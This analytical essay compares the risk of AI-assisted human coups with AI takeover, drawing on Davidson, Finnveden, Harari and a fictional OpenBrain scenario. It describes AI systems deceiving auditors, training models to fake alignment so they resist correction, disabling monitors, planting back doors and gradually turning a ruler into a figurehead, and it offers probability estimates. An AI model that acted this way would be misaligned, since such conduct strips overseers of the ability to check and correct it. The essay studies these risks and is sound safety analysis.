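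People plotting to seize power without human supporters would have to trust AI to do it for them. They also couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control, because most people would oppose the plot. A government that puts AI in charge of its drones can employ thousands of inspectors, but plotters would risk exposure with every inspector they recruited. If each person they tell has a 2% chance of exposing them, the chance that nobody does is about 82% with ten confidants and under 2% with 200. Plotters could confide in a few trusted friends but not in a large team of inspectors, so they would have to leave most of the checking to AI, perhaps to copies of the system they are worried about.

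This applies less to a president who builds a loyal robot army in the open. He can claim a legitimate purpose, and military engineers can test the robots for misalignment as usual until he gives an order they would object to. A chief executive who secretly makes an AI system loyal to himself has to start avoiding his engineers much earlier.

Finnveden's argument also weakens part of the case for expecting people to seize power first. That case rests on how much a misaligned system would have to do alone, such as gaining control of weapons and computers without anyone noticing. A human plotter does much of this for the system. He switches off monitoring that might expose him, grants access to restricted systems, and uses the authority of his office to get the AI what it needs. So a system too weak to take over a country by itself might do so with a chief executive's help.

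### Cutting corners and recruiting allies

In an online exchange with Finnveden, Davidson lists steps a plotter would probably take that would greatly increase the risk of AI takeover. The plotter might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass audits it ought to fail. He might deploy it widely without proper safeguards, or get one company's systems into the armed forces. He might carry out an AI adviser's plan that he doesn't fully understand and nobody independent has checked.

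Teaching an AI to deceive auditors may be the most dangerous of these. An AI that can make its successor loyal to a chief executive without the monitors noticing could pass on some other aim in the same way.

A plotter who gives an AI model a secret loyalty may also have to train it in a way that makes his mistakes permanent. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that companies keep training their models after release, and that later training could erase the loyalty. To prevent this, the plotter would have to train the model to resist changes to its values, if necessary by pretending to be aligned when it detects signs that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. But if his training had given the model a slightly different aim from the one he wanted, it would also resist his attempts to correct that aim.

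A misaligned AI might be able to seek out plotters itself. Davidson suggests that it could "divide and rule" by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence for itself in the process. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo (2020) describes a similar case, in which the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers and was often heavily outnumbered. He exploited local conflicts to win allies, who were crucial in helping him capture strategic ports.

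The comparison is loose, because those allies brought their own armies, whereas an AI's human allies would mainly contribute passwords, money and legal authority. But those may be exactly what the AI lacks. An AI system that advises many officials could make the same offer to a general and a president without either knowing about the other. Davidson notes that the strategy becomes harder where institutions stop people from gaining power illegitimately, since the AI then has less to offer them.

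### A chief executive's invisible coup

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a plot of this kind from beginning to end. The story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional company whose models are called Agent-3, Agent-4 and so on. By July 2027, Agent-3 does most of the company's research. The chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside, and he wonders whether he could make OpenBrain's AI secretly loyal to him.

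He lacks the technical skill to do it and doesn't dare ask his engineers. But he has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and whose conversations nobody records. The more they discuss the plan, the more convinced he becomes that it would work. The main obstacle is a set of AI monitors that would alert human staff to suspicious activity.

In August, OpenBrain's chief executive tells a few submissive employees that he is secretly investigating spies, and they give him the access he still needs. With the monitors off, copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's models on a corrupted dataset. Agent-4 then appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules, but its real goal is to advance the chief executive's interests.

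The government steps in too late. The president sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access to the AI and leaves him with one vote among several. Some other members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It then makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to the chief executive too.

In 2028 the president effectively shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and gives their computers to Agent-5. The rivals' suspicious executives have their own AI systems audit Agent-5, but it is capable enough to deceive them, and the audits find nothing. When the Pentagon asks Agent-5 to develop the AI for autonomous weapons, it hides back doors in the code. It also writes speeches for OpenBrain's chief executive and promotes favourable stories about him on social media. He never needs to use the weapons. An ally wins the presidency,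 and the chief executive holds the real power from behind the scenes.

The scenario's politics are its least convincing part. Many ambitious people would be competing for power, and media manipulation strong enough to put one man above all of them would be hard to hide, unless Agent-5 were far better at politics than any human. The scenario also gives one company a clear lead, without which rival systems could constrain Agent-5. But the early steps need less extraordinary abilities, just an AI that does most of the research, an executive with too many permissions and a few employees who don't ask questions.

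### Instilling a loyalty that nobody can check

The plot depends on two assumptions, which the AI Futures Project calls (A) and (B). Under (A), developers solve alignment in time, so AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend, and the chief executive can get a loyal AI. Under (B), confidently assessing a system's goals remains harder than instilling them, so nobody, including the auditors, discovers the plot.

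The AI Futures Project admits that the two assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to see how developers could make sure a system has the right goals if they can't tell what its goals are. It thinks holding both assumptions is fairly common at the leading AI companies, though safety researchers there tend to be more pessimistic about (A). The project itself thinks (A) may well be false.

The assumptions don't contradict each other. Most vaccinations work even though nobody tests the patient afterwards, so a training method could work reliably without a check on each model. But doctors trust vaccines because researchers tested them in trials. A developer could build a similar record with weaker models, whose goals are easier to assess, and then hope that the method still works on stronger ones. The chief executive would be relying on that hope for a system more capable than any whose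 goals people had been able to check.

The limited evidence on (A) is mixed. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on examples of insecure computer code. The models then endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans, although the examples had nothing to do with values. A loyalty could spread in a similar way. Banerjee imagines an attacker who trains a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few topics and ends up with one that supports authoritarian regimes everywhere.

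Yet two studies that planted loyalties in models, including Lamerton and Roger's, found that the models behaved as intended and that the loyalty didn't spread to other behaviour. Banerjee concludes that misgeneralisation may not be much of an obstacle. That is reasonable for the narrow loyalties in those studies, but a coup would need a model that served one person's interests for years in situations nobody had foreseen. The plotter could at least notice that something was wrong with a model that praised dictators. A model that behaved loyally in every test but had a different aim would be much more dangerous for him.

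Davidson suggests that the assumptions can be reconciled if (B) holds for outsiders but not for the plotter. In the AXRP interview, he says a company could have sophisticated internal tests for scheming that its AI has never learned to fool, and could then train the AI to deceive the cruder tests that outside auditors use. The company would still have good reason to trust its own results.

This would work for a company whose alignment researchers were in on the plot, but the chief executive in the scenario has no expertise and can't ask his alignment team to check a loyalty they don't know about. Copies of Agent-3 planted the loyalty while the monitors were off, so he has only Agent-3's word that they planted the right one. Banerjee notes that if a plotter did have a way to check, defenders might discover the same method and use it against him.

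Some versions of (A) would also make the plot harder. If developers could solve alignment only by slowing down under government supervision, the AI Futures Project expects that officials would be watching the company too closely for a plot to stay secret. So the scenario is most plausible if alignment is easy enough to solve without slowing down but the results are too hard to check.

### Why the two takeovers look alike

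If Agent-3 had been misaligned all along and wanted power for itself, it would still have encouraged the chief executive, asked him to switch off the monitors, and reported that the retraining had gone well. Agent-4 would still have dissuaded the other committee members from seizing power. Passing its aims on to Agent-5 without alerting anyone would have been the same task whether or not Agent-4 was loyal. Agent-5 would have had the same reasons to deceive its auditors, plant back doors in the weapons and make the chief executive popular.

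The AI Futures Project writes that the two scenarios "look basically identical from the outside". They also look much the same to the chief executive. The committee has taken away his special access, so he depends entirely on the systems' loyalty, which he can't check. Loyal and misaligned systems could act the same as long as he wanted things that also helped a misaligned system gain power, and during a coup that would include almost everything he wanted.

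Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 coup attempts, each relying on a different AI system, and that all of them overthrow the government. If 8 of the systems are misaligned and would take power if they could, those 8 take it for themselves, while the 12 loyal systems hand it to the plotters.

Suppose nobody had attempted a coup and ordinary oversight had stopped half of the misaligned systems before they could act. AI would have taken over in 4 cases, and nobody would have seized power in the other 16. The attempts therefore doubled the number of AI takeovers and caused 12 human ones.

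| | AI takeover | Human takeover | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coup attempts | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Coup attempts: who holds power | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Coup attempts: who appears to hold power | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The last row assumes that 3 of the 8 misaligned systems keep the plotter in place as a front. Anyone counting new rulers would then see 15 human takeovers and 5 AI ones. The coup attempts would seem to have added only one AI takeover to the 4 that would have happened anyway, when they had really added four. People would also seem to hold power in 75% of cases rather than the true 60%.

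Attempted power grabs cause the most extra AI takeovers where ordinary oversight would otherwise have kept misaligned AI under control. If oversight would have stopped all 8 misaligned systems, the attempts cause 8 extra takeovers, but if it would have stopped none, they cause no extra ones, because those systems would have taken power anyway.

### What a successful coup would show

One participant in the online discussion suggested that a human takeover would prevent an AI one by ending the race between developers, which causes much of the danger. Finnveden replied that human takeovers would come disproportionately from situations in which nobody would otherwise have seized power. All 12 human takeovers in the example come from such situations. But the example leaves out AI systems that don't exist yet, and a ruler who halted development might prevent a dangerous one from being built.

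Finnveden agrees that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race inside that country would be over. The coup would also be evidence of alignment, he argues, because the AI systems would have shown that they could take over a country and then given power straight back to the person who instructed them.

Davidson doubts both points. He would still expect reckless competition between countries, and he thinks a coup's success is fairly weak evidence that the AI is aligned. If a misaligned system found a human useful for taking over the United States, it might still find that person useful while it gathered more power.

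The more often misaligned systems would leave their plotters in office, the less a successful coup shows that a plotter's system is loyal. In 8 of the 20 coups the system is misaligned, so each plotter starts with a 40% chance of having a misaligned system. If all 8 remove their plotters immediately, any plotter still in office can be sure his system is loyal. If 3 of the 8 keep their plotters, 15 plotters seem to be in charge and 3 of them have misaligned systems, so the chance falls to 20%. If all 8 keep their plotters, the chance stays at 40%, and the coup's success is no evidence of loyalty.

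Davidson adds that a coup would be evidence of negligence. Almost nobody wants a coup, and measures such as better security and alignment audits would make one harder. If a country had let one happen, he would expect its developers to have neglected basic alignment work too. Suppose this raised the chance of misalignment from 40% to 60%. Out of 40 attempts, 24 would involve misaligned systems. If the same share of misaligned systems as before kept their plotters, 9 would do so, as would the 16 loyal systems. A plotter who seemed to have succeeded would face a 9 in 25, or 36%, chance that his system was misaligned, almost as high as the 40% in the original example.

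Finnveden conceded part of this. He allowed that the argument about the race fails if two countries are very close, though a country with a big lead could probably end the international race as well. He also recognized that the disagreement was partly about definitions. If the AI is almost certain to end up in control and is using the leader only temporarily, the result could be called an AI takeover from the start. His claim would then hold, because few genuine human takeovers would later turn into AI ones. If such cases count as human takeovers instead, AI would be quite likely to displace the ruler after a human takeover. Finnveden pointed out that, under either definition, the coup would do equally little to prevent AI from ending up in control.

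Davidson's argument about the evidence is more convincing, at least for the first months after a coup. A new ruler would still have to deal with foreign governments and with officials who expected to take orders from a person, so a patient AI system would have obvious uses for him. Finnveden's inference would be stronger if the system had good reason to remove the ruler but didn't, for example if it let him retrain it.

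### Whether the danger would deter a plotter

The AI Futures Project suggests that an executive who understood that his AI might be disloyal might decide against a coup, because he would need to be unreasonably confident in its loyalty to attempt one. Similarly, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued to Davidson that the heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so even a one in 20 chance that the AI was deceiving them should deter them.

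Davidson wasn't convinced, because an executive who was already willing to release the model would have accepted some risk of misalignment, and Davidson doesn't see why training the model to be loyal to the executive would make it more likely to have other aims. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread his AI more widely than he had otherwise planned. Davidson agreed that a plotter would probably want to deploy his AI faster than other companies deployed theirs, since a coup would be much less certain to succeed if a rival's AI controlled half the military. This gave him some hope, because an executive who worried about misalignment would hesitate to deploy that quickly. But he expects companies to deploy their AI almost everywhere anyway, and Filan agreed that deploying 20% more would probably not be decisive.

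*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* is more pessimistic, and suggests that many plotters might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. That is a guess about character, and it implies very strong preferences. A plotter who values ruling at 1 and an AI takeover at 0 would accept a 90% risk only if he valued his present life at less than 0.1. At Filan's risk of one in 20, he would go ahead if he valued it at less than 0.95.

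Holding back is less attractive to him if he expects to lose his position anyway, as the chief executive in the scenario does, or if he thinks AI might take over even without a plot. In the example of 20 attempts, the risk of AI takeover is 40% with a plot and 20% without one. If his present life is worth v, plotting is worth 0.6 to him and holding back is worth 0.8v, so he plots if v is below 0.75. If he thought holding back was perfectly safe, he would plot only if v were below 0.6. Fear of AI takeover can therefore make a plot more attractive to someone who thinks AI might take over even if he holds back.

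The risk of losing control to the AI would also be least likely to deter the people who underestimate it most. Suppose ten executives all face a 40% risk, but their own estimates range from 5% to 75%. Those who think the risk is 5% are the most likely to go ahead. Fear could thus reduce the number of attempts without making the remaining ones any safer. The AI might also encourage plotters to underestimate the risk, since a plotter who can't consult his engineers will probably ask it whether the plan is safe.

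Some plotters might even know that their AI is misaligned. A comment on *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the possibility that a chief executive could strike a deal with such a model to serve him for an agreed period. He would know that its loyalty was temporary, but bet that he could secure his own position before it ended.

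## How a ruler could become a figurehead for his own AI

Unlike a chief executive who struck such a deal, most rulers would not know when their AI's loyalty was due to end. Many would have come to power without AI and brought it into government later to watch their rivals and manage their officials. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could seize power most easily "by ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", rather than by escaping from a laboratory. Tiberius was the Roman emperor whose guard commander nearly ruled in his place.

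### Why a dictator's subordinates are dangerous

Autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from the public. Harari told Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that generals, governors and relatives assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. The pattern is less stark today because modern dictators also face popular uprisings, but their success also depends on subordinates. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in 1989 after mass protests, once the army had changed sides.

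A dictator could use AI to escape this dependence. Harari says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that Ceaușescu's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers, and still couldn't keep track of everyone all the time. Cameras, phones and AI could do it with far fewer people. AI might also fix a weakness of the Soviet system, whose central officials couldn't analyse all the information they received.

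The AI then becomes the ruler's most powerful subordinate. Harari imagines a surveillance algorithm in 2050 that wakes a dictator at four in the morning to report that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks for permission to strike first. The algorithm could explain its evidence, but that would take a couple of weeks. The dictator may die within the hour if he distrusts it, but if he trusts it, he will kill whomever it names and so become its puppet.

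The algorithm doesn't need much credibility for this to work. Let q be the probability that the warning is true, and count being overthrown as a loss of 1. Removing the minister costs the dictator c, whether or not the minister is guilty. Ignoring the warning has an expected cost of q, so he does better to remove the minister if

q > c.

If the minister is easy to replace and c is only 0.1, the dictator will act on a warning that he thinks is 85% likely to be false. But the minister may be one of the last people who could tell him that the algorithm is wrong. If counting that loss raises c to 0.5, he should act only on warnings that are more likely true than false. A dictator who ignores that loss could purge his independent sources one by one, each time for what looks like a good reason.

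Harari thinks dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies because an AI would have to manipulate only one person. He also expects regimes that treat their leader as infallible to readily believe that a machine is infallible. Harari has said that the only thing missing is for the people higher up to trust the algorithm enough. But a dictator who distrusts everyone may distrust his AI too. Many autocracies also have more than one powerful person. Senior members of a ruling party may have their own staff and sources, and an AI would have to deceive many of them. Harari's argument is strongest for a dictator who has already sidelined his party and his generals.

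### From adviser to real ruler

If a dictator adopts one AI system for his whole government, the system could become the real ruler in five steps without openly disobeying an order.

The AI begins by filtering what the ruler reads. Thousands of reports reach his office every day, and the AI selects and summarises twenty. He can still check its work easily by reading a random sample of the rest or phoning a provincial governor.

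Next, the AI proposes the ruler's options. When workers go on strike, for example, it gives him three options and he picks one. He makes every decision, but the AI may never offer him an option that would reduce its own role. To correct this, he needs advisers who can draft a fourth option, and he probably still employs some.

The system then carries out his decisions by sending instructions to the police, the banks and the power stations, and it reports on the results. Orders no longer pass through officials who might have noticed if one made no sense. The dictator can take the work back, but the state will run badly while he rebuilds the ministries.

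After that, the system screens officers for disloyalty and recommends promotions, including those of the engineers who maintain it and the guards at its data centres. Anyone who distrusts the system may get a poor loyalty score. This is probably the last step at which the dictator could reverse course. As long as some of the people who command troops or have access to the data centres owe their jobs to him and not to the system, he can order them to shut it down.

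Finally, nobody can replace the AI system. The dictator may still be entitled to order a shutdown, but either nobody will carry out the order or the state will collapse if they do. From then on, he is a figurehead whenever the system's aims conflict with his.

He could therefore reverse course until the fourth step, but he might stop seeing any reason to as early as the first. A system that controls what he reads can leave out the evidence against itself. By the time that evidence reaches him some other way, removing the system may already do too much harm. The same rule applies, with c now standing for the harm from doing without the system. At the first step c might be 0.05, so a slight suspicion would justify switching the system off. If the state could barely survive without it, c might be 0.9, and he would keep it even if he thought it 80% likely to be disloyal.

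A ruler could try to avoid becoming a figurehead by having people supervise the AI from the start, but an institution strong enough to restrain the AI might also restrain him. Harari calls this the dictator's dilemma.

### Sejanus and the mayors of the palace

Harari's main historical example is Lucius Aelius Sejanus, commander of the emperor Tiberius's bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard. The historian Daniel Immerwahr complains in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points", so the details are worth checking.

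Augustus, the first emperor, had deliberately kept the guard weak by dividing its command between two prefects and scattering its troops around Rome. Sejanus became sole commander in AD 15, when his father, who had shared the post, left to govern Egypt. Within about five years, Sejanus had moved the troops into a single camp. According to Tacitus's *Annals*, he argued that scattered soldiers became unruly, that they could respond better to an emergency together, and that discipline would improve away from the city's attractions. A minister could give equally sensible reasons for merging a state's separate AI systems.

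Sejanus also appointed the guard's officers. In AD 26 Tiberius left Rome and eventually settled on Capri. Tacitus writes that Sejanus encouraged him to leave because this would let Sejanus control access to the emperor, and because soldiers carried most of the letters. With Tiberius away, Sejanus destroyed his opponents through treason trials.

Yet Tiberius won. His sister-in-law Antonia is said to have warned him. He sent the Senate letters, some praising Sejanus and some attacking his friends, so that Sejanus's supporters no longer knew whom to back. He also chose Naevius Sutorius Macro, a former head of Rome's night watch, to take over the guard. In October AD 31 Sejanus went to the Senate expecting a promotion, but instead heard a letter ordering his arrest, and he died the same day.

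To regain power, Tiberius needed a message that Sejanus hadn't intercepted and armed men whom Sejanus didn't control. If an AI had read every message and picked every commander, Tiberius would have had neither. Replacing Sejanus also put Macro in the same dangerous post. In Harari's account, Macro had Tiberius killed a few years later, although ancient writers disagree about how the emperor died.

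Sejanus may not have been the usurper the comparison requires. Tacitus's account of his fall is lost, the surviving accounts differ on who moved first, and modern historians doubt that he was plotting to seize power. Tiberius also stayed on Capri after Sejanus's death, so he may not have needed much persuading to go there.

In the Frankish kingdom, which covered much of western Europe in the early Middle Ages, a family of officials succeeded in taking power from the kings. The king originally appointed the mayor of the palace to manage his household. After 687 one family dominated the office and passed it from father to son, so the king no longer chose who ran his government. Einhard writes in *The Life of Charlemagne* that the last kings kept the title, the long hair and the throne, but gave ambassadors answers that the mayor had suggested or even imposed. They lived on an allowance from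 the mayor and the income of one small estate. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, deposed Childeric III and became king himself.

Einhard had reason to exaggerate. He had grown up under the protection of Pepin's son Charlemagne, and portraying the old dynasty as useless made the new one look more legitimate. History Today's *The Death of Einhard the Historian* adds that he copied the Roman biographer Suetonius so closely that some historians question the book's value as a source. But the main point, that the mayors governed in the kings' name, doesn't depend on details such as the size of the royal estate.

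Pepin's family dominated the office of mayor for more than 60 years before taking the crown. A king was useful while the Franks still expected one from the old dynasty, and according to Einhard, Pepin needed a decree from the pope to become king. An AI might keep a figurehead for similar reasons. The Frankish kings lost control once they could no longer choose the next mayor. A ruler would be in a similar position if his AI trained its own successor.

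### Where the likeness fails

Sejanus and the mayors were ambitious men, so their careers show what a subordinate in such a position can do, but not whether an AI would want to do it. Harari argues that an algorithm could seek power without any human greed, and cites GPT-4's lie to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. But GPT-4 lied during a test to finish a task that researchers had given it, so the lie is poor evidence that it wanted to rule.

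A ruler can also examine an AI in ways that Tiberius couldn't examine Sejanus. He can invent a plot, plant the evidence and see what the system reports. He can repeat the test on a thousand separate copies, none of which can see the others' answers. He can keep an old copy off the network and ask it to assess the same reports as the current one. If the old copy clears the defence minister and the current one recommends executing him, the ruler has a reason to investigate. He can also retrain a system that gives bad advice, while Tiberius could do little with Sejanus except remove him.

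These methods only work if the ruler has engineers whom the system didn't select and tests realistic enough that the system doesn't recognise them as tests. Comparing the system with an older copy would reveal a change in its aims, but if the system had been disloyal from the beginning, the older copy might give the same false answers.

Other differences make an AI more dangerous than a courtier. Harari points out that despotism relies on terror, and the secret police can't imprison an algorithm or threaten its family. A system with goals might have reason to avoid deletion, so threats could have some effect, but they could also give it a reason to act first. Deleting one copy of an AI wouldn't end its power the way killing Sejanus ended his, because the other copies would keep running. Macro was able to move against Sejanus because Sejanus had become too busy running the empire to keep up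 with the details of Rome's security. A system that could read every message at once would be less likely to make that mistake.

A dictator may find it hard to define loyalty for an AI. Russia's constitution guarantees free speech and forbids censorship, but Harari says hardly any Russian takes these promises at face value, and he asks how engineers would teach a chatbot not to believe them. Today's models can probably recognise the hypocrisy, but the regime would have to train them to profess one set of rules while following another, which is a skill a disloyal system would also need.

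### Playing AI systems off against each other

Rulers have always faced the risk that armed subordinates will overthrow them, and political scientists have studied how they guard against it. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built parallel armed forces to balance the regular army, and created several security agencies that watched the army and each other.

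An AI has no relatives, so methods that depend on them would not work, but a ruler could adapt the others. He could buy his surveillance system from one company and his military system from another, and have a third company's system audit both. He could also keep a human guard that takes no orders from any of these systems.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data from 110 countries over 50 years and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who balanced the army with rival forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But the army could resent these forces enough to attempt a coup, and fighting between them and the army could turn a coup into a civil war.

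Using several AI suppliers could involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a ruler has five systems, each with a 20% chance of being disloyal, and a takeover requires at least three of them. If the companies built them independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one is disloyal, but only about a 6% chance that three or more are. Compared with buying one system, the ruler is more likely to have a disloyal one but less likely to lose power. If all five are copies of one model, the chance that three or more are disloyal rises to 20%, the same risk he would face with a single system.

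Rival forces also help protect a ruler because they may lose out in a coup. A presidential guard has a reason to fight for the president if it expects the generals to disband it after a coup. AI systems with different aims could have a similar reason to report each other's takeover attempts, since each might gain nothing if another succeeded. Copies of a single model with the same aim would have no such reason, and even systems from different companies could share faults or agree to divide what they gained.

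The ruler can make such agreements harder by keeping the systems on separate networks and rewarding any system that exposes another. But rewards for exposing plots also encourage false accusations, and Sejanus gained much of his influence through those. When two systems accuse each other, the ruler needs people who can examine the evidence themselves. Otherwise he has to guess which system to believe, and that system will become more powerful.

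Divided systems also work less well together. An army that can't see the police's intelligence will respond more slowly, and a ruler who faces a war or an uprising will be tempted to merge their systems. Augustus also divided command, and the division ended soon after his death.

### Whether democracies are safer

An AI that learned to manipulate a US president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. Harari asks how it would deal with a Senate filibuster. Elections are another obstacle, because a new president brings new advisers, who may use a different AI. A democracy already has the kind of rival institutions that a dictator would have to create, and they have their own legal powers.

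These checks are weaker where one person can act alone, as a US president can when ordering a nuclear strike. They also depend on separate sources of information. If congressional staff, judges' clerks and journalists all rely on the same model, a fault in it could mislead them all, much as it would mislead a dictator who consults five copies of it.

Officials in democracies also use systems they don't understand. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because an algorithm called COMPAS had rated him as likely to commit more crimes. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew how COMPAS had calculated the rating, because its owner treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis appealed, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016.

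COMPAS wasn't seeking power, and the judge was free to ignore it. But the appeal gave the state's highest court a chance to require that officials understand the systems they rely on, and the court declined. Courts that are good at catching abuses by people may be less able to notice when officials depend on software.

Harari thinks such opacity is in one respect worse for democracies than for dictatorships. Voters and judges can't correct what they don't understand, whereas a dictatorship benefits when outsiders don't understand it well enough to hold it to account. CleanTechnica (2024) quotes him asking whether electing a human president would then become "just an empty ceremony". As with gradual disempowerment, the presidency could become ceremonial without any one AI capturing the president.

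Democracies have an advantage mainly against an AI that tries to rule through a single leader, and only while their institutions remain separate. An elected president who put the army, the courts and the civil service under one AI system would give up that advantage.

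## How likely each outcome is judged to be, and which would be worse

No president has yet put every institution under one AI system, so there is no record of how often this leads to a human dictator and how often to an AI one. Researchers can only offer personal estimates, and most have answered different questions.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, puts the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He considers current risks low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

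Members of the AI Futures Project guess that if the world avoids AI takeover, there is a 2% to 20% chance that the chief executive of an AI company will use AI to become dictator. Davidson estimates about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Without AI, the chance of a coup would be perhaps 2%.

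| Who | Outcome | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | None | 10 years | About 35% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | None | 10 years | Over 10% |
| AI Futures Project | A company head becomes dictator | No AI takeover | Not stated | 2% to 20% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | None stated | 30 years | About 10% |

### Why the figures don't line up

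An AI takeover need not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power. This excludes systems that some human group controls and power that AI systems gain by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the deal. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that causes extinction. So although his 35% looks more than three times as high as Hubinger's figure, the two may be about equally worried about extinction.

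Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance of extinction, is harder to convert into a chance of AI takeover. It implies a 40% chance if a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, but only 10% if all of them do. The chance of takeover could be even lower if some of the extinction risk comes from people using AI to build weapons.

The two estimates also cover different periods, which makes them harder to compare. Spread evenly over 30 years, Davidson's 10% comes to about 3.5% a decade, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure. But Davidson expects the risk to be highest after AI becomes extremely powerful and before governments have adapted to it. If that period falls within the next ten years, most of his 10% falls in the same decade as Shlegeris's 35%. A coup in one country would also leave the rest of the world outside the new ruler's control, at least at first, whereas Redwood's definition of AI takeover requires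 AIs to hold nearly all power everywhere.

Better-known estimates are even vaguer. People in the field call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some mean extinction by it and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover a human dictatorship as well as an AI one. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but he gave no probability that developers will do this.

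Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing any probability of existential risk from AI. Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, no field has a record of predicting one, and the public takes "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, yet he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside a lab may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

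Gold is right that nobody should read much into the difference between 10% and 13%. Estimates of human takeover have a slightly firmer basis, because coups have a long history. But 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and none has yet relied on AI to replace soldiers. Rough guesses are still useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent and how large a disagreement would have to be to change the ranking.

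### Putting both outcomes on one scale

The AI Futures Project's estimate applies only if AI takeover doesn't happen, so it can't be set directly beside Shlegeris's. Let p be the probability of AI takeover, and q the probability of human takeover given no AI takeover. The overall probability of human takeover is then (1 − p)q, and it is the likelier of the two only if

q > p/(1 − p).

If p is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, the project's range of 2% to 20% becomes 1.3% to 13%, so AI takeover is about 3 to 27 times as likely. Lower values of p make this ratio smaller.

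| AI takeover (p) | Human takeover if q = 2% | Human takeover if q = 20% | q needed for human takeover to be likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 19% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 16% | 25% |
| 35% | 1.3% | 13% | 54% |

The ranking reverses once p falls below about 17% at the top of the project's range, or below 2% at the bottom. Most of the disagreement about which outcome is more likely could therefore come from disagreement about alignment, even among people with similar views of chief executives' ambitions.

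The project's figure is also too low for this purpose because it leaves out heads of state, who have the more direct route to an automated army. It also leaves out small groups, and the team says including them would raise the probability. At Shlegeris's 35%, these omitted cases would have to add at least 34 percentage points to the team's highest guess for human takeover to be the more likely outcome. If p is 10% and the figure for chief executives is 5%, just over 6 points would be enough.

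If avoiding AI takeover means avoiding it for good, the formula gives the chance that a person seizes power and keeps it, and leaves out cases where a person seizes power but later loses it to a misaligned system. If such cases make up 12 of Shlegeris's 35 percentage points for AI takeover, and q is 20%, people seize power first in 25% of futures and AI seizes it directly in 23%. AI ends up in control in 35% of futures, and people in only 13%.

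Some people think a direct AI takeover is the less likely danger. One participant in an online debate about gradual disempowerment put its chance at about 10%, assuming developers take precautions, and gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, or to extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The 40% includes outcomes in which people hold the power and outcomes in which nobody does, so it doesn't show that this person expects a human ruler.

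### What surveys of researchers add

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees that February. Fifty-nine let them publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The question didn't distinguish AI takeover from human takeover or from catastrophes unrelated to AI. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. Another thought extinction was less than 10% likely but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. A human dictatorship might count for some respondents and not for others,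 so we can't derive p or q from the 25%.

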